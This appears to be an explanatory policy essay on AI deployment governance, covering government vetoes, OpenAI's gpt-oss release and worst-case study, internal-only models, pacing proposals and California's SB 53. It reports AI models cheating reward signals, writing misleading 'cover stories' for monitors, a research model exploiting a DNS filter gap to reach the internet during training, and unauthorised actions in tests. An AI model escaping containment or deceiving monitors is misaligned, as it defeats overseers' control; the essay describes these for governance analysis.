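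These problems would be easier to handle if accounts of a deployment recorded separately whether the user and the developer consented. In an escape like the one at OpenAI, neither consents. In a theft or a forced handover, the user consents but the developer doesn't, and in an ordinary release both do. In June the government stopped the release of Fable 5 because other people might be harmed, even though the developer and its customers had consented to it.

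### Whether the government should have a veto

There is a good case for letting the government block a release. Outsiders bear much of the harm if a model goes wrong, and its developer may be afraid of falling behind. A veto that applies to every developer reduces that fear, because a company that has to wait knows its domestic rivals may have to wait too. The government might also know about attackers or targets that the company doesn't. Companies sometimes stop a release themselves, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but they don't have to.

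A second opinion can also catch mistakes. Suppose a developer wrongly approves 10% of dangerous models, and the government, judging independently, also wrongly approves 10%. If a release needs both approvals, only 1% of dangerous models get through. But if the government can also order a deployment that the developer opposes, only the government's judgment counts, and the figure goes back up to 10%. The case for letting the government block releases therefore doesn't support letting it compel them, as Hegseth threatened to do.

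Requiring both approvals also blocks more safe models. If each side independently rejects 10% of them, 19% will be blocked. More than 1% of dangerous models would get through if officials relied on the developer's own tests, as the FAA relied on Boeing's, because both sides would tend to make the same mistakes.

The more serious objection is that officials may use a veto for political reasons. Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" when he ordered agencies to drop it, and a federal judge found that the government had punished it for its opinions. There is no evidence that the June shutdown was a reprisal. A different department ordered it, after a report of a real weakness. But the officials gave Anthropic so little explanation that outsiders would have struggled to tell a safety decision from a political one.

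Fear of punishment can also make dangers harder to discover. If reporting a weakness can lead to an overnight shutdown, a developer has less reason to let outsiders look for weaknesses or to be frank about what they find. In the Pentagon case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the penalties threatened to "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand how the technology could go wrong. Any regulator would depend on those people for information.

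The government is also a customer. In April, while the Pentagon was calling Anthropic a threat to national security, news reports said that the NSA, part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos. In May the administration defended the designation in court while working out how to use the same model against cyber threats, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The government might be tempted to approve a dangerous model because it wants to use it, or to hold up a safe one to get better terms.

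Courts can correct some abuses, but they are slow and often unwilling to question national security decisions. Anthropic got its first court order 17 days after it sued over the Pentagon's penalties, and waited more than five months for the same judge's final ruling. The June shutdown lasted only 18 days. A developer facing a shutdown order needs protection when the government issues it, starting with a written explanation of the danger. In an emergency, the government could send the explanation after the shutdown, and could keep it secret if publishing it would help attackers. With an explanation, Anthropic could have fixed the fault or answered the evidence, and an independent reviewer could have checked whether the fault was as minor as the company said.

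## Publishing weights that cannot be recalled: OpenAI's gpt-oss

Anthropic could obey the June shutdown order only because it had not published Fable 5's weights. A published model is as hard to recall as a stolen one, and far more people have copies.

A company that sells access to a model can watch for misuse, ban customers and add a new safeguard when someone bypasses an old one. It can no longer do this for a model once it publishes the weights, as OpenAI did in August 2025 with a pair of language models called gpt-oss. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that determined attackers could retrain the models to ignore their safety training, and that OpenAI could not then add safeguards or revoke access. OpenAI can publish a safer version, but users can keep running the original.

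Many honest users want a model that its developer can't control. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that these users can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it to their own work and rely on it to stay the same.

### Two delays and a release

OpenAI decided to publish weights partly because of competition. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had succeeded with open models, Sam Altman admitted that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness, according to Fortune (2025). In March he announced that OpenAI would publish a reasoning model, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019.

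OpenAI postponed the release twice. According to ActuIA, a French AI news site, Altman attributed the first delay, in June, to an unexpected technical breakthrough. The second, in July, was for safety tests. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes Altman as saying that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back." The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, as writing "This one can't be deprecated", meaning that OpenAI couldn't retire the model as it retires its older products.

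OpenAI released the models on 5 August, about three weeks later than planned. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, can run on a single powerful AI chip, and the smaller one can run on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory.

### The worst-case study

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI measured how dangerous a misuser could make gpt-oss-120b. Developers of open-weight models had usually tested how often the released model refused dangerous requests, but the researchers objected that a determined attacker can change the model. They considered an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

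OpenAI first produced a version of gpt-oss that almost never refused requests and was about as capable as the original. It then tried to make the model as good as possible at biology and at hacking, and tested the results. It did not release the altered models.

For comparison, they used OpenAI's closed model o3 and three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, the lower of the two danger thresholds in its safety framework, but was already treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology.

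| Test | Result for the altered gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Four biology tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | About the same as o3 on average, and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| OpenAI's own biology tests | One point above o3 on one test and below it on the others |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | 3 percentage points below o3 |
| Attacks on five simulated computer networks | 0% without hints, like every other model tested |

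The altered model was good at answering written questions about biology but worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Its failures at hacking were mostly general, such as managing its time badly and giving up too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts in private on a copy of the software, but that many on a live system would probably attract attention.

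OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High in biology or hacking even after this treatment. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add a little to the biological abilities of open-weight models, but would not significantly advance them. By this assessment, gpt-oss was not a known danger. The case is still relevant because a company could use the same reasoning to publish a more dangerous model.

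The study was unusually thorough, but the researchers admitted that they might have underestimated the model. They used fairly simple tools and a limited set of tasks, and some scores had margins of error several points wide. OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations made by three outside reviewers, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. If someone finds a better way to draw out a model's abilities a year after its release, the developer of a closed model can test it again and tighten the safeguards, but anyone can apply the new method to the gpt-oss weights already published.

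The comparison with other open-weight models probably erred in the other direction. OpenAI did not alter those models to make them more dangerous, so it likely underestimated how dangerous they already were and overestimated how much danger gpt-oss added.

### A baseline that moved during the tests

OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the altered gpt-oss was generally better. Partway through the tests, Moonshot released Kimi K2 and Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI added both models to the comparison and concluded that they had caught up with the altered gpt-oss in biology.

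This was a marginal-risk argument, and OpenAI was right to update it when new models appeared. Releasing gpt-oss added less risk once other companies had published more capable models, but gpt-oss itself was no less dangerous. A developer that relies only on such comparisons can publish almost anything if it waits for somebody else to publish something similar.

OpenAI also judged that gpt-oss was below High, so it didn't rely only on comparisons with other models. A company that published a model above High because a similar one was already available would have only the marginal-risk argument to justify the release.

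### How small additions add up

Suppose that existing open-weight models create a 1% chance per year of a catastrophic attack, and that each new release raises this chance by a fifth.

| Number of new releases | Chance of an attack per year | Added by the latest release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | |
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.2 percentage points |
| 5 | 2.5% | 0.4 percentage points |
| 10 | 6.2% | 1.0 percentage point |

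Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds at most about one percentage point to the chance of an attack, but together they have made an attack six times as likely. This can happen without any developer being dishonest or reckless, as long as each compares its model only with the one before.

Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases could "progressively push the frontier to high or critical levels" without any one of them making an obvious jump, and recommended considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk. Developers could also keep the baseline fixed. If all ten developers in the example had compared their models with those available at the start, the last would have had to report an increase of 5.2 points.

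AI models' hacking ability has grown quickly since the gpt-oss study. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that at the end of 2025 every publicly tested model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, a test of long hacking operations. Closed models began solving some of its tasks in early 2026, and Kimi K3, which Moonshot released that July, has since solved some too.

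Test scores also don't measure everything a release can add. A new model may be no more capable than existing ones but cheaper or easier to run, which would give more people the same abilities. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they had compared models only by their scores and that ease of use might matter too.

### The open-weight models of 2026

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones range from about three to seven months. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match earlier scores by closed models. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the typical lag at about four months.

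The lag in hacking seems to be longer. Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, ranks Zhipu's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model at hacking. AISI estimates the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025, according to The Decoder. In tests quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*, AISI found a wider gap on long operations that combine many steps.

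The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly worse at hacking than the latest closed models. But TechInformed reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to attack systems during the tests.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 24 times as many as gpt-oss-120b. Most people could not run it on their own computers, though they could rent the necessary chips.

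These lags suggest how long a closed model's safeguards can keep its abilities away from the public. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If open-weight models remain six or seven months behind in hacking, one that matches Astra could appear in March or April 2027. It might take longer, since Astra's most worrying results came from long operations. Unless its developer withheld such a model, anyone could download it and remove its safeguards.

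### The case for publishing anyway

Supporters of publication reply that withholding one model does not remove the others. In the example above, if the tenth developer withheld its model, the yearly chance of an attack would still be 5.2%. If a rival published an equally capable model three months later, withholding would have lowered the risk by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

This reply is correct but incomplete. It means a developer should weigh the danger of publishing against what honest users would lose by waiting, and both may be small if a substitute is only months away. A short delay is worth more if defenders use it to repair software that the model could attack. The reply is also weaker for the most capable open-weight model, which has no existing substitute, and weaker still if other developers would hold back too.

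Defenders need capable models as well. Hugging Face analysed the July break-in with the open-weight GLM-5.2 after closed models refused to help. Developers can give approved defenders special access to closed models, as OpenAI does with Astra, but a small organisation under attack may not have approval. Outside researchers can also examine an open-weight model without asking its developer's permission.

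These arguments appear in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. Its signatories accept that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that defenders need models comparable to attackers' models, and that closed models can also be stolen or misused, or fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They want policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

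The letter came eight days after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reported 32 initial signatories, and Microsoft later counted more than 270. OpenAI signed but Anthropic did not, according to Nichols's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, thought the letter was meant to discourage the US government from restricting open-weight models after what had happened to Fable 5. Mozilla, which also signed, says Washington debated a ban and decided against it.

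Many of the signatories would profit from wider use of open-weight models. Nvidia, for example, could sell more chips, as Shepard (2026) pointed out in Fortune. That doesn't make their arguments wrong, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the opposite view because it sells access to closed models.

The weakest part of the letter is its request for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That rule is reasonable for a product that a company can recall, but thousands of people may have copies of published weights by the time anyone demonstrates a harm. OpenAI was more cautious with gpt-oss and looked for possible harms before publishing it.

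### Use in attacks and added harm

Attackers are now using open-weight models. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said attackers were combining hacking frameworks, programs that direct AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The resellers provide unauthorised access to closed models.

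Faisal (2026) reported in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some of the attacks disabled services and others gave intruders a foothold inside a network. One framework, Artex, was reportedly used to break into the European Commission in October.

It is harder to know how much of this harm happened because developers published weights. Suppose criminals use a newly published model in 100 attacks. If 80 of them would have gone ahead with an older open-weight model or resold access to a closed one, the new model's publication is responsible for only 20. The NCSC mentioned both open-weight models and resellers, but Martin gives no figures for either, and names six hacking frameworks but none of the models that attackers ran with them. Anthropic has also found attackers misusing its closed models, so this kind of crime does not require published weights.

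The NCSC found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that their tools gave them no new capability. Ordinary security measures could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. This is some evidence that open-weight models have not yet made new kinds of attack possible. Three weeks earlier, Martin (2026) had reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen attacks rise in line with the number of software flaws AI was helping to find.

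But the agency also said that AI made attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper, and it linked the lower cost partly to open-weight models. A criminal who can afford to attack a thousand organisations instead of ten does more harm, even with old methods. The gpt-oss study could not have detected this added harm because it measured the model's capabilities, not how many more people would carry out attacks if the model were free.

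Better evidence would come from investigators who recorded which model an attacker used and what that attacker could do before the model was released. Such records are easier to get for closed models, because their developers can look at what users asked and publish what they find. Nobody can do that for a model running on a criminal's own computer. A lack of reported attacks using gpt-oss would therefore be only weak evidence that publishing it was harmless.

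## Keeping a dangerous model inside the company

A developer that is afraid of its own model can let nobody outside the company use it. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have been debating whether to do this with their strongest models. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November) that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release these models. Mills cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates.

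The sources described two technical problems. Companies train their models partly by reinforcement learning, and a more capable model is better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include getting around safety measures. The strongest models have also become harder to monitor, because they write down less of their reasoning and sometimes write a misleading "cover story" for the people checking it. Some insiders think researchers can fix these problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

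Two dozen anonymous sources can't establish how common these doubts are, especially since worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. But many staff are openly worried about the pace of development. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warning that capabilities might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI down. They did not say existing models were unfit for release, so the statement supports only part of what the Axios sources said.

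Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. If so, the people with the power to hold a model back don't fully believe in a danger their staff know about.

### Why internal use is a deployment

Under one proposal, the companies would keep their most capable models for themselves. Mills reports that outsiders might still get some access through products for business, science and mathematics.

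The company's staff would still use such a model to write code, run experiments and analyse the results, which requires giving it access to the company's code and computers. The model would then be acting on the world outside its test environment, so this is a deployment even if the company never sells it. An error in the code it writes can end up in a product. The model can also help train its successor, and a flaw in the training tasks or tests it designs may carry over to the next model.

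An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

OpenAI had trouble with another internal model, which could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. OpenAI let a limited number of staff use it under monitoring, and they saw unwanted behaviour that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on this behaviour, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access. This is a fairly good argument for trying a model on a small scale before releasing it, and also evidence that a model can pass its tests and still misbehave when staff begin to use it.

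A company that lets its staff use a model it believes is dangerous has chosen to deploy it. This can lead to a deployment the company did not choose, because an agent with legitimate access to the company's code and servers has fewer barriers to get past than one in a sealed test.

### OpenAI's pause in September

On 20 September, a research model at OpenAI got onto the internet during training, according to the IANS news agency report *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The model was practising searches on a stored copy of the web, and OpenAI had set up its network to send all the model's traffic there. But the model found a gap in the filter on the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, and used the gap to reach a public chatbot.

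OpenAI stopped that training run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all use of them with tools, until it had confirmed the repair and attacked the system to look for more gaps. The pause ended on 1 October. By including tool use, OpenAI acknowledged that its own use of the models was risky even when it wasn't training them.

OpenAI had written a safety case for its training. It defines a safety case as a comprehensive, structured, evidence-based argument about risk, of the kind used in other safety-critical industries. IANS quotes the company as saying that this one "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". It also assumed that monitors would detect any attempt that succeeded. Writing down the assumptions made it easier to see which one had failed, but OpenAI had relied on that assumption until an AI agent proved it wrong.

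The company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It admits they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new and complex behaviour.

### OpenAI's November rules

OpenAI published new safety rules for models in development on 18 November. Frontier training now runs without live internet access. OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Each model needs a safety case and must pass one review before staff can use it and another before release. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

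The ban on live internet access is an improvement if OpenAI has removed the connection itself. The agent in September was also supposed to be offline, but it had a connection that OpenAI was relying on a filter to block.

The 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order, and in July OpenAI was slow to realise that anything was wrong. The automatic stop avoids this delay when a model reaches the internet. It would not have helped on 27 June, when the alarm was about agents moving through OpenAI's own network. A halt also can't undo what an agent has already done, such as copying a password to an outside server.

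Testing the barriers with AI makes sense, because agents have repeatedly found holes that people missed. But OpenAI then depends on those models to search thoroughly and report what they find.

The strictest rules apply during training, when the model is least useful. To help staff with their work, a model needs access to real systems, so OpenAI then relies more on alignment tests and monitoring. Its tests missed the unwanted behaviour of the model that disproved Erdős's conjecture, and GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. The review before internal use is therefore important, but its value depends on whether reviewers are willing to refuse a model that their colleagues want for research.

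### Anthropic's November decisions

Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks over the summer, after incidents that included Claude Mythos 5's unauthorised actions in a test by the UK AI Security Institute.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would use the time to improve its security and the model's alignment. Smaller-scale research continued. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that the company was moving more than 100 technical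 employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

Together, the last two decisions come close to the internal-only arrangement the staff were debating. From the fifteenth day, Anthropic can use a new model to help build a better one, while the public waits for the filters. This order makes sense if the main danger is misuse by criminals, but much less sense if AI might speed up AI research until people can't control the results, which is one of Amodei's reasons for wanting to slow down.

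### How much time the delays buy

The AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, explains that the estimate assumes research and development continue during the delay. Researchers can keep improving their methods with the models they already have, so the run that starts in January should benefit from what they learn in the meantime. Lifland thinks the project's model slightly underestimates the postponement, but the delay probably still moves the date of greatest danger by far less than six weeks.

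A waiting period has more effect because it applies again to each new model. Amodei proposed that the law require a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. The table gives estimates for this and other measures.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) |
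| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, and 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same project's model to estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and the 60-day wait by 126 days. The delay is limited because research continues with the best model that has already finished its waiting period, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

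These numbers are very uncertain. Lifland gives medians from wide ranges, and for the longer wait generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Gould and Bostock's estimate would share any error in the project's model, so it is not independent evidence. The AI Futures Project also wants AI companies to pause research as soon as possible, so it has a reason to emphasise how little the milder measures achieve.

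*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial". Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, because a delay can use up much of a company's lead and still barely postpone the danger. The estimate also leaves out what Anthropic does with the time. If the new model's weights are much harder to steal in January than they would have been in November, the delay was worthwhile even if it didn't postpone the danger.

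In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. By the AI Futures Project's estimates, neither Anthropic's own measures nor a 90-day waiting period would add even one year.

### Arguments for and against internal use

The best argument for keeping a model internal is that it limits misuse. Criminals can't jailbreak a model they can't reach, and rivals can't train their own models on its answers. The company also knows who its users are and can cut them off quickly.

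Keeping a dangerous model inside the company does less to prevent theft, because a model that nobody can buy is more tempting to steal. It also does not remove the danger posed by the model itself. Fewer people use an internal model, but some of them work on the systems that train its successors, where an undetected flaw could do the most lasting damage.

Internal use also hides problems from the public. Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards after Anthropic released the model, but they could not have tested a model that only Anthropic's staff used. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, welcomed the decision but said that such choices "should not solely depend on the company's voluntary process", according to the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. His point applies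 even more to an internal model, because outsiders may not know that the company has a decision to make.

Another objection is that the companies would become too powerful. If a company's private models were far better than anything on sale, the company could make discoveries in science or hacking that nobody else could match or check. The undisclosed cryptographic discoveries behind the NSA's warning in December are an early example.

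It is less clear whether internal use would speed up the race. Serving customers takes computing power that a company could use for research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes an illustrative company that uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research and 19% for serving customers. If it stopped serving customers and moved that 19% to capabilities research, it would have 30% more computing power for that research. But it would lose the revenue that pays for its chips, so it might fall behind within a year or two. A company that keeps only its newest model internal could avoid this by continuing to sell the older ones.

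Secrecy could also make the race worse. A company might use it to build a lasting lead, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A rival that can't see what the company has may assume it is far ahead and hurry to catch up.

Larsen and Dean want companies to shift computing power from capabilities research to serving customers, which is almost the reverse of internal-only use. In their example, the company cuts capabilities research to 19% of its computing power and raises the share for customers to 51%. They think the greatest danger is AI that rapidly improves AI, and serving customers leaves less computing power for that. People who worry more about criminals with powerful hacking tools will prefer to keep the model inside. A company could address both dangers by withholding the model from the public and restricting its use in capabilities research, but then the model would earn little money and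 give the company little advantage over its rivals. Few companies would do this for long unless their competitors had to do it too.

### Proposals for shared limits

In his September essay, Amodei proposed a three-step plan. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, as banks sometimes do for their supervisors. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with government help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic has committed to the first step and begun working with embedded evaluators.

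In November Amodei outlined a law to make some of this compulsory. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models. The government could block internal training and use as well as public release, through a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The waiting period would limit how quickly companies could use each new model to improve the next. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

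OpenAI's chief scientist has also proposed industry-wide limits on AI development. Mills quotes Sam Altman as calling the proposal "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile". OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports both joint action by the companies and government measures that change their incentives and make monitoring easier. OpenAI promised detailed proposals on pacing.

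It is reasonable to be suspicious when leading companies ask for limits on their industry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slower race could help Anthropic keep its lead, which is a good reason not to let it write the rules or judge whether it has followed them. This concern doesn't justify rejecting outside evaluators, who would make Anthropic's conduct easier to check.

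### What would make the limits binding

If only one company waits, its rivals gain an advantage. If Anthropic produced four new frontier models in a year, a 14-day wait for each would keep its best model out of capabilities research for up to 56 days of that year, while a rival that didn't wait would lose no time. A law that imposed the same wait on both would remove this advantage, but the voluntary White House accord of September can't.

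The law would have to cover internal use. If it restricted only public releases, companies could comply by keeping their strongest models inside and using them to build stronger ones. The law would also have to define what counts as a new model. Amodei's proposed waiting period applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", but a company could make ten improvements of 5% each and end up with a model 63% better, without any one step looking significant. Each model should therefore be compared with the last one that went through a full waiting period.

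Someone also has to check that companies comply. Embedded evaluators could look at records of which models researchers were using, provided the company could not dismiss them for reporting a violation. Larsen and Dean propose a limit that might be easier to audit, under which no company could use more than 15% of its computing power for capabilities research. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their computing power, and an independent auditor would check the figures. They roughly estimate that this would delay the most rapid AI-driven progress by a year if the limit began in January 2027. A company might still disguise capabilities research as safety work or customer service, so auditors would need to see what each computing job was doing as well as how many chips it used.

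The government would need the power to stop a company that broke the rules. Lifland supports giving it this power over internal use, but doubts that any procedure can avoid disputed judgments while the science of measuring AI risk is so immature. Officials' handling of Fable 5 has given companies reason to fear such judgments. A company could more easily appeal a finding that it had exceeded a 15% limit than an official's opinion that its model was too dangerous.

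Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they have complied with the law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, but thinks liability alone isn't enough because the incentives are misaligned. A company that expects to win the race may accept the risk of a lawsuit.

American law would not bind companies in China. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A waiting period that delayed American progress by four months would probably preserve some of that lead, but a one-year delay could use it up. The lead might shrink by less than the delay, because Chinese companies copy some of their progress from American ones. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that slower American progress would leave China with less capable models to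 distil and less advanced methods to steal. But Lifland also thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so it would probably require an agreement with China.

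## Which governance tools act on which route

Governments can reduce the danger by slowing development, requiring better security, keeping a product off the market, making companies pay for harm, or protecting employees who report it. Which of these would have helped in a given case depends on how the deployment came about.

| Case | Who knew of the danger | Who decided | What competition did | Could anyone reverse it? | What stopped it |
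|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Some OpenAI staff, each with part of the picture | OpenAI restarted the test; nobody approved the attack | No documented role | Mostly, because the models stayed on OpenAI's servers | The victim's monitoring |
| EternalBlue | NSA officials | The thieves and later attackers | Spying on rivals was the reason to keep the flaw secret | No | Patches, and for WannaCry a researcher's kill switch |
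| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing engineers in part; after the first crash, Boeing and the FAA | Boeing and the FAA | Hurried the redesign and discouraged pilot training | Yes, by grounding the fleet | A second crash, then regulators |
| Company safety limits | Company leaders | The same leaders | Anthropic cited it when it dropped its pause; OpenAI did not when it released GPT-6 Astra | Yes | Nothing, though OpenAI cancelled a later model |
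| Fable 5 | Anthropic, which had warned of misuse | Anthropic, then the Commerce Department | No documented role | Yes | An export-control order, for 18 days |
| Pentagon's demand | Anthropic, which told the Pentagon | The two sides disagreed | A rival took the work | Only by the Pentagon, once it had a copy | Anthropic's refusal, for its own model |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI, which judged the danger low | OpenAI | Encouraged publication and raised the baseline | No | Nothing |
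| Internal models | Many staff; executives perhaps less | The companies | Made the models valuable for research | Yes, while the weights stay inside | Temporary pauses by the companies |

For policy, whether a deployment can be reversed matters as much as whether the developer chose it. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are out, so controls on them have to work before then, whether the developer would otherwise publish the weights or lose control of them.

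The cases also differ in who needed the information. An earlier warning might have helped Hugging Face and the hospitals hit by WannaCry, because they had to defend themselves against a danger that someone else already knew about. The people in charge at Boeing already had the power to stop, and the difficulty was getting them to use it.

### Security and containment standards

A security standard sets the defences a company must have around its model weights and tests. It changes the incentives of managers who would otherwise save time or money at the expense of outsiders. It also reduces the competitive disadvantage of being careful.

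No American law sets such a minimum for frontier models. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has some bearing on the security of internal deployments, though Booth was nearly right to report that July that no laws governed it. The law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework describing how they protect unreleased weights and manage the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. METR's guide to these laws, *Frontier AI regulations*, explains that the framework's commitments are legally binding.

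The weakness is that each company writes its own commitments. A company that promises only to protect its models from ordinary criminals, and does so, has complied even if any competent spy agency could steal them. It can also weaken the promise if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company covered.

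Defense One (2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam was looking for ways to make containment measures a legal requirement instead of leaving them voluntary for developers. A detailed list of measures would soon be out of date, because AI keeps making attackers better. A rule that required companies to hire skilled attackers every few months, and to fix the weaknesses they found, would be easier to keep current.

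No security standard restrains a developer that wants to deploy. OpenAI could have guarded the gpt-oss weights perfectly and still published them. Better security would not have solved Boeing's problem either, because it did not involve a stolen aircraft.

### What SB 53 counts as an incident

A reporting rule makes it harder for a company to keep a failure private and gives other people a chance to protect themselves. Under SB 53, developers must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only the state's attorney general can sue a company that doesn't report.

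The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
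- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens during an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property losses. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or murder without meaningful human oversight; or evading its developer's or user's control.

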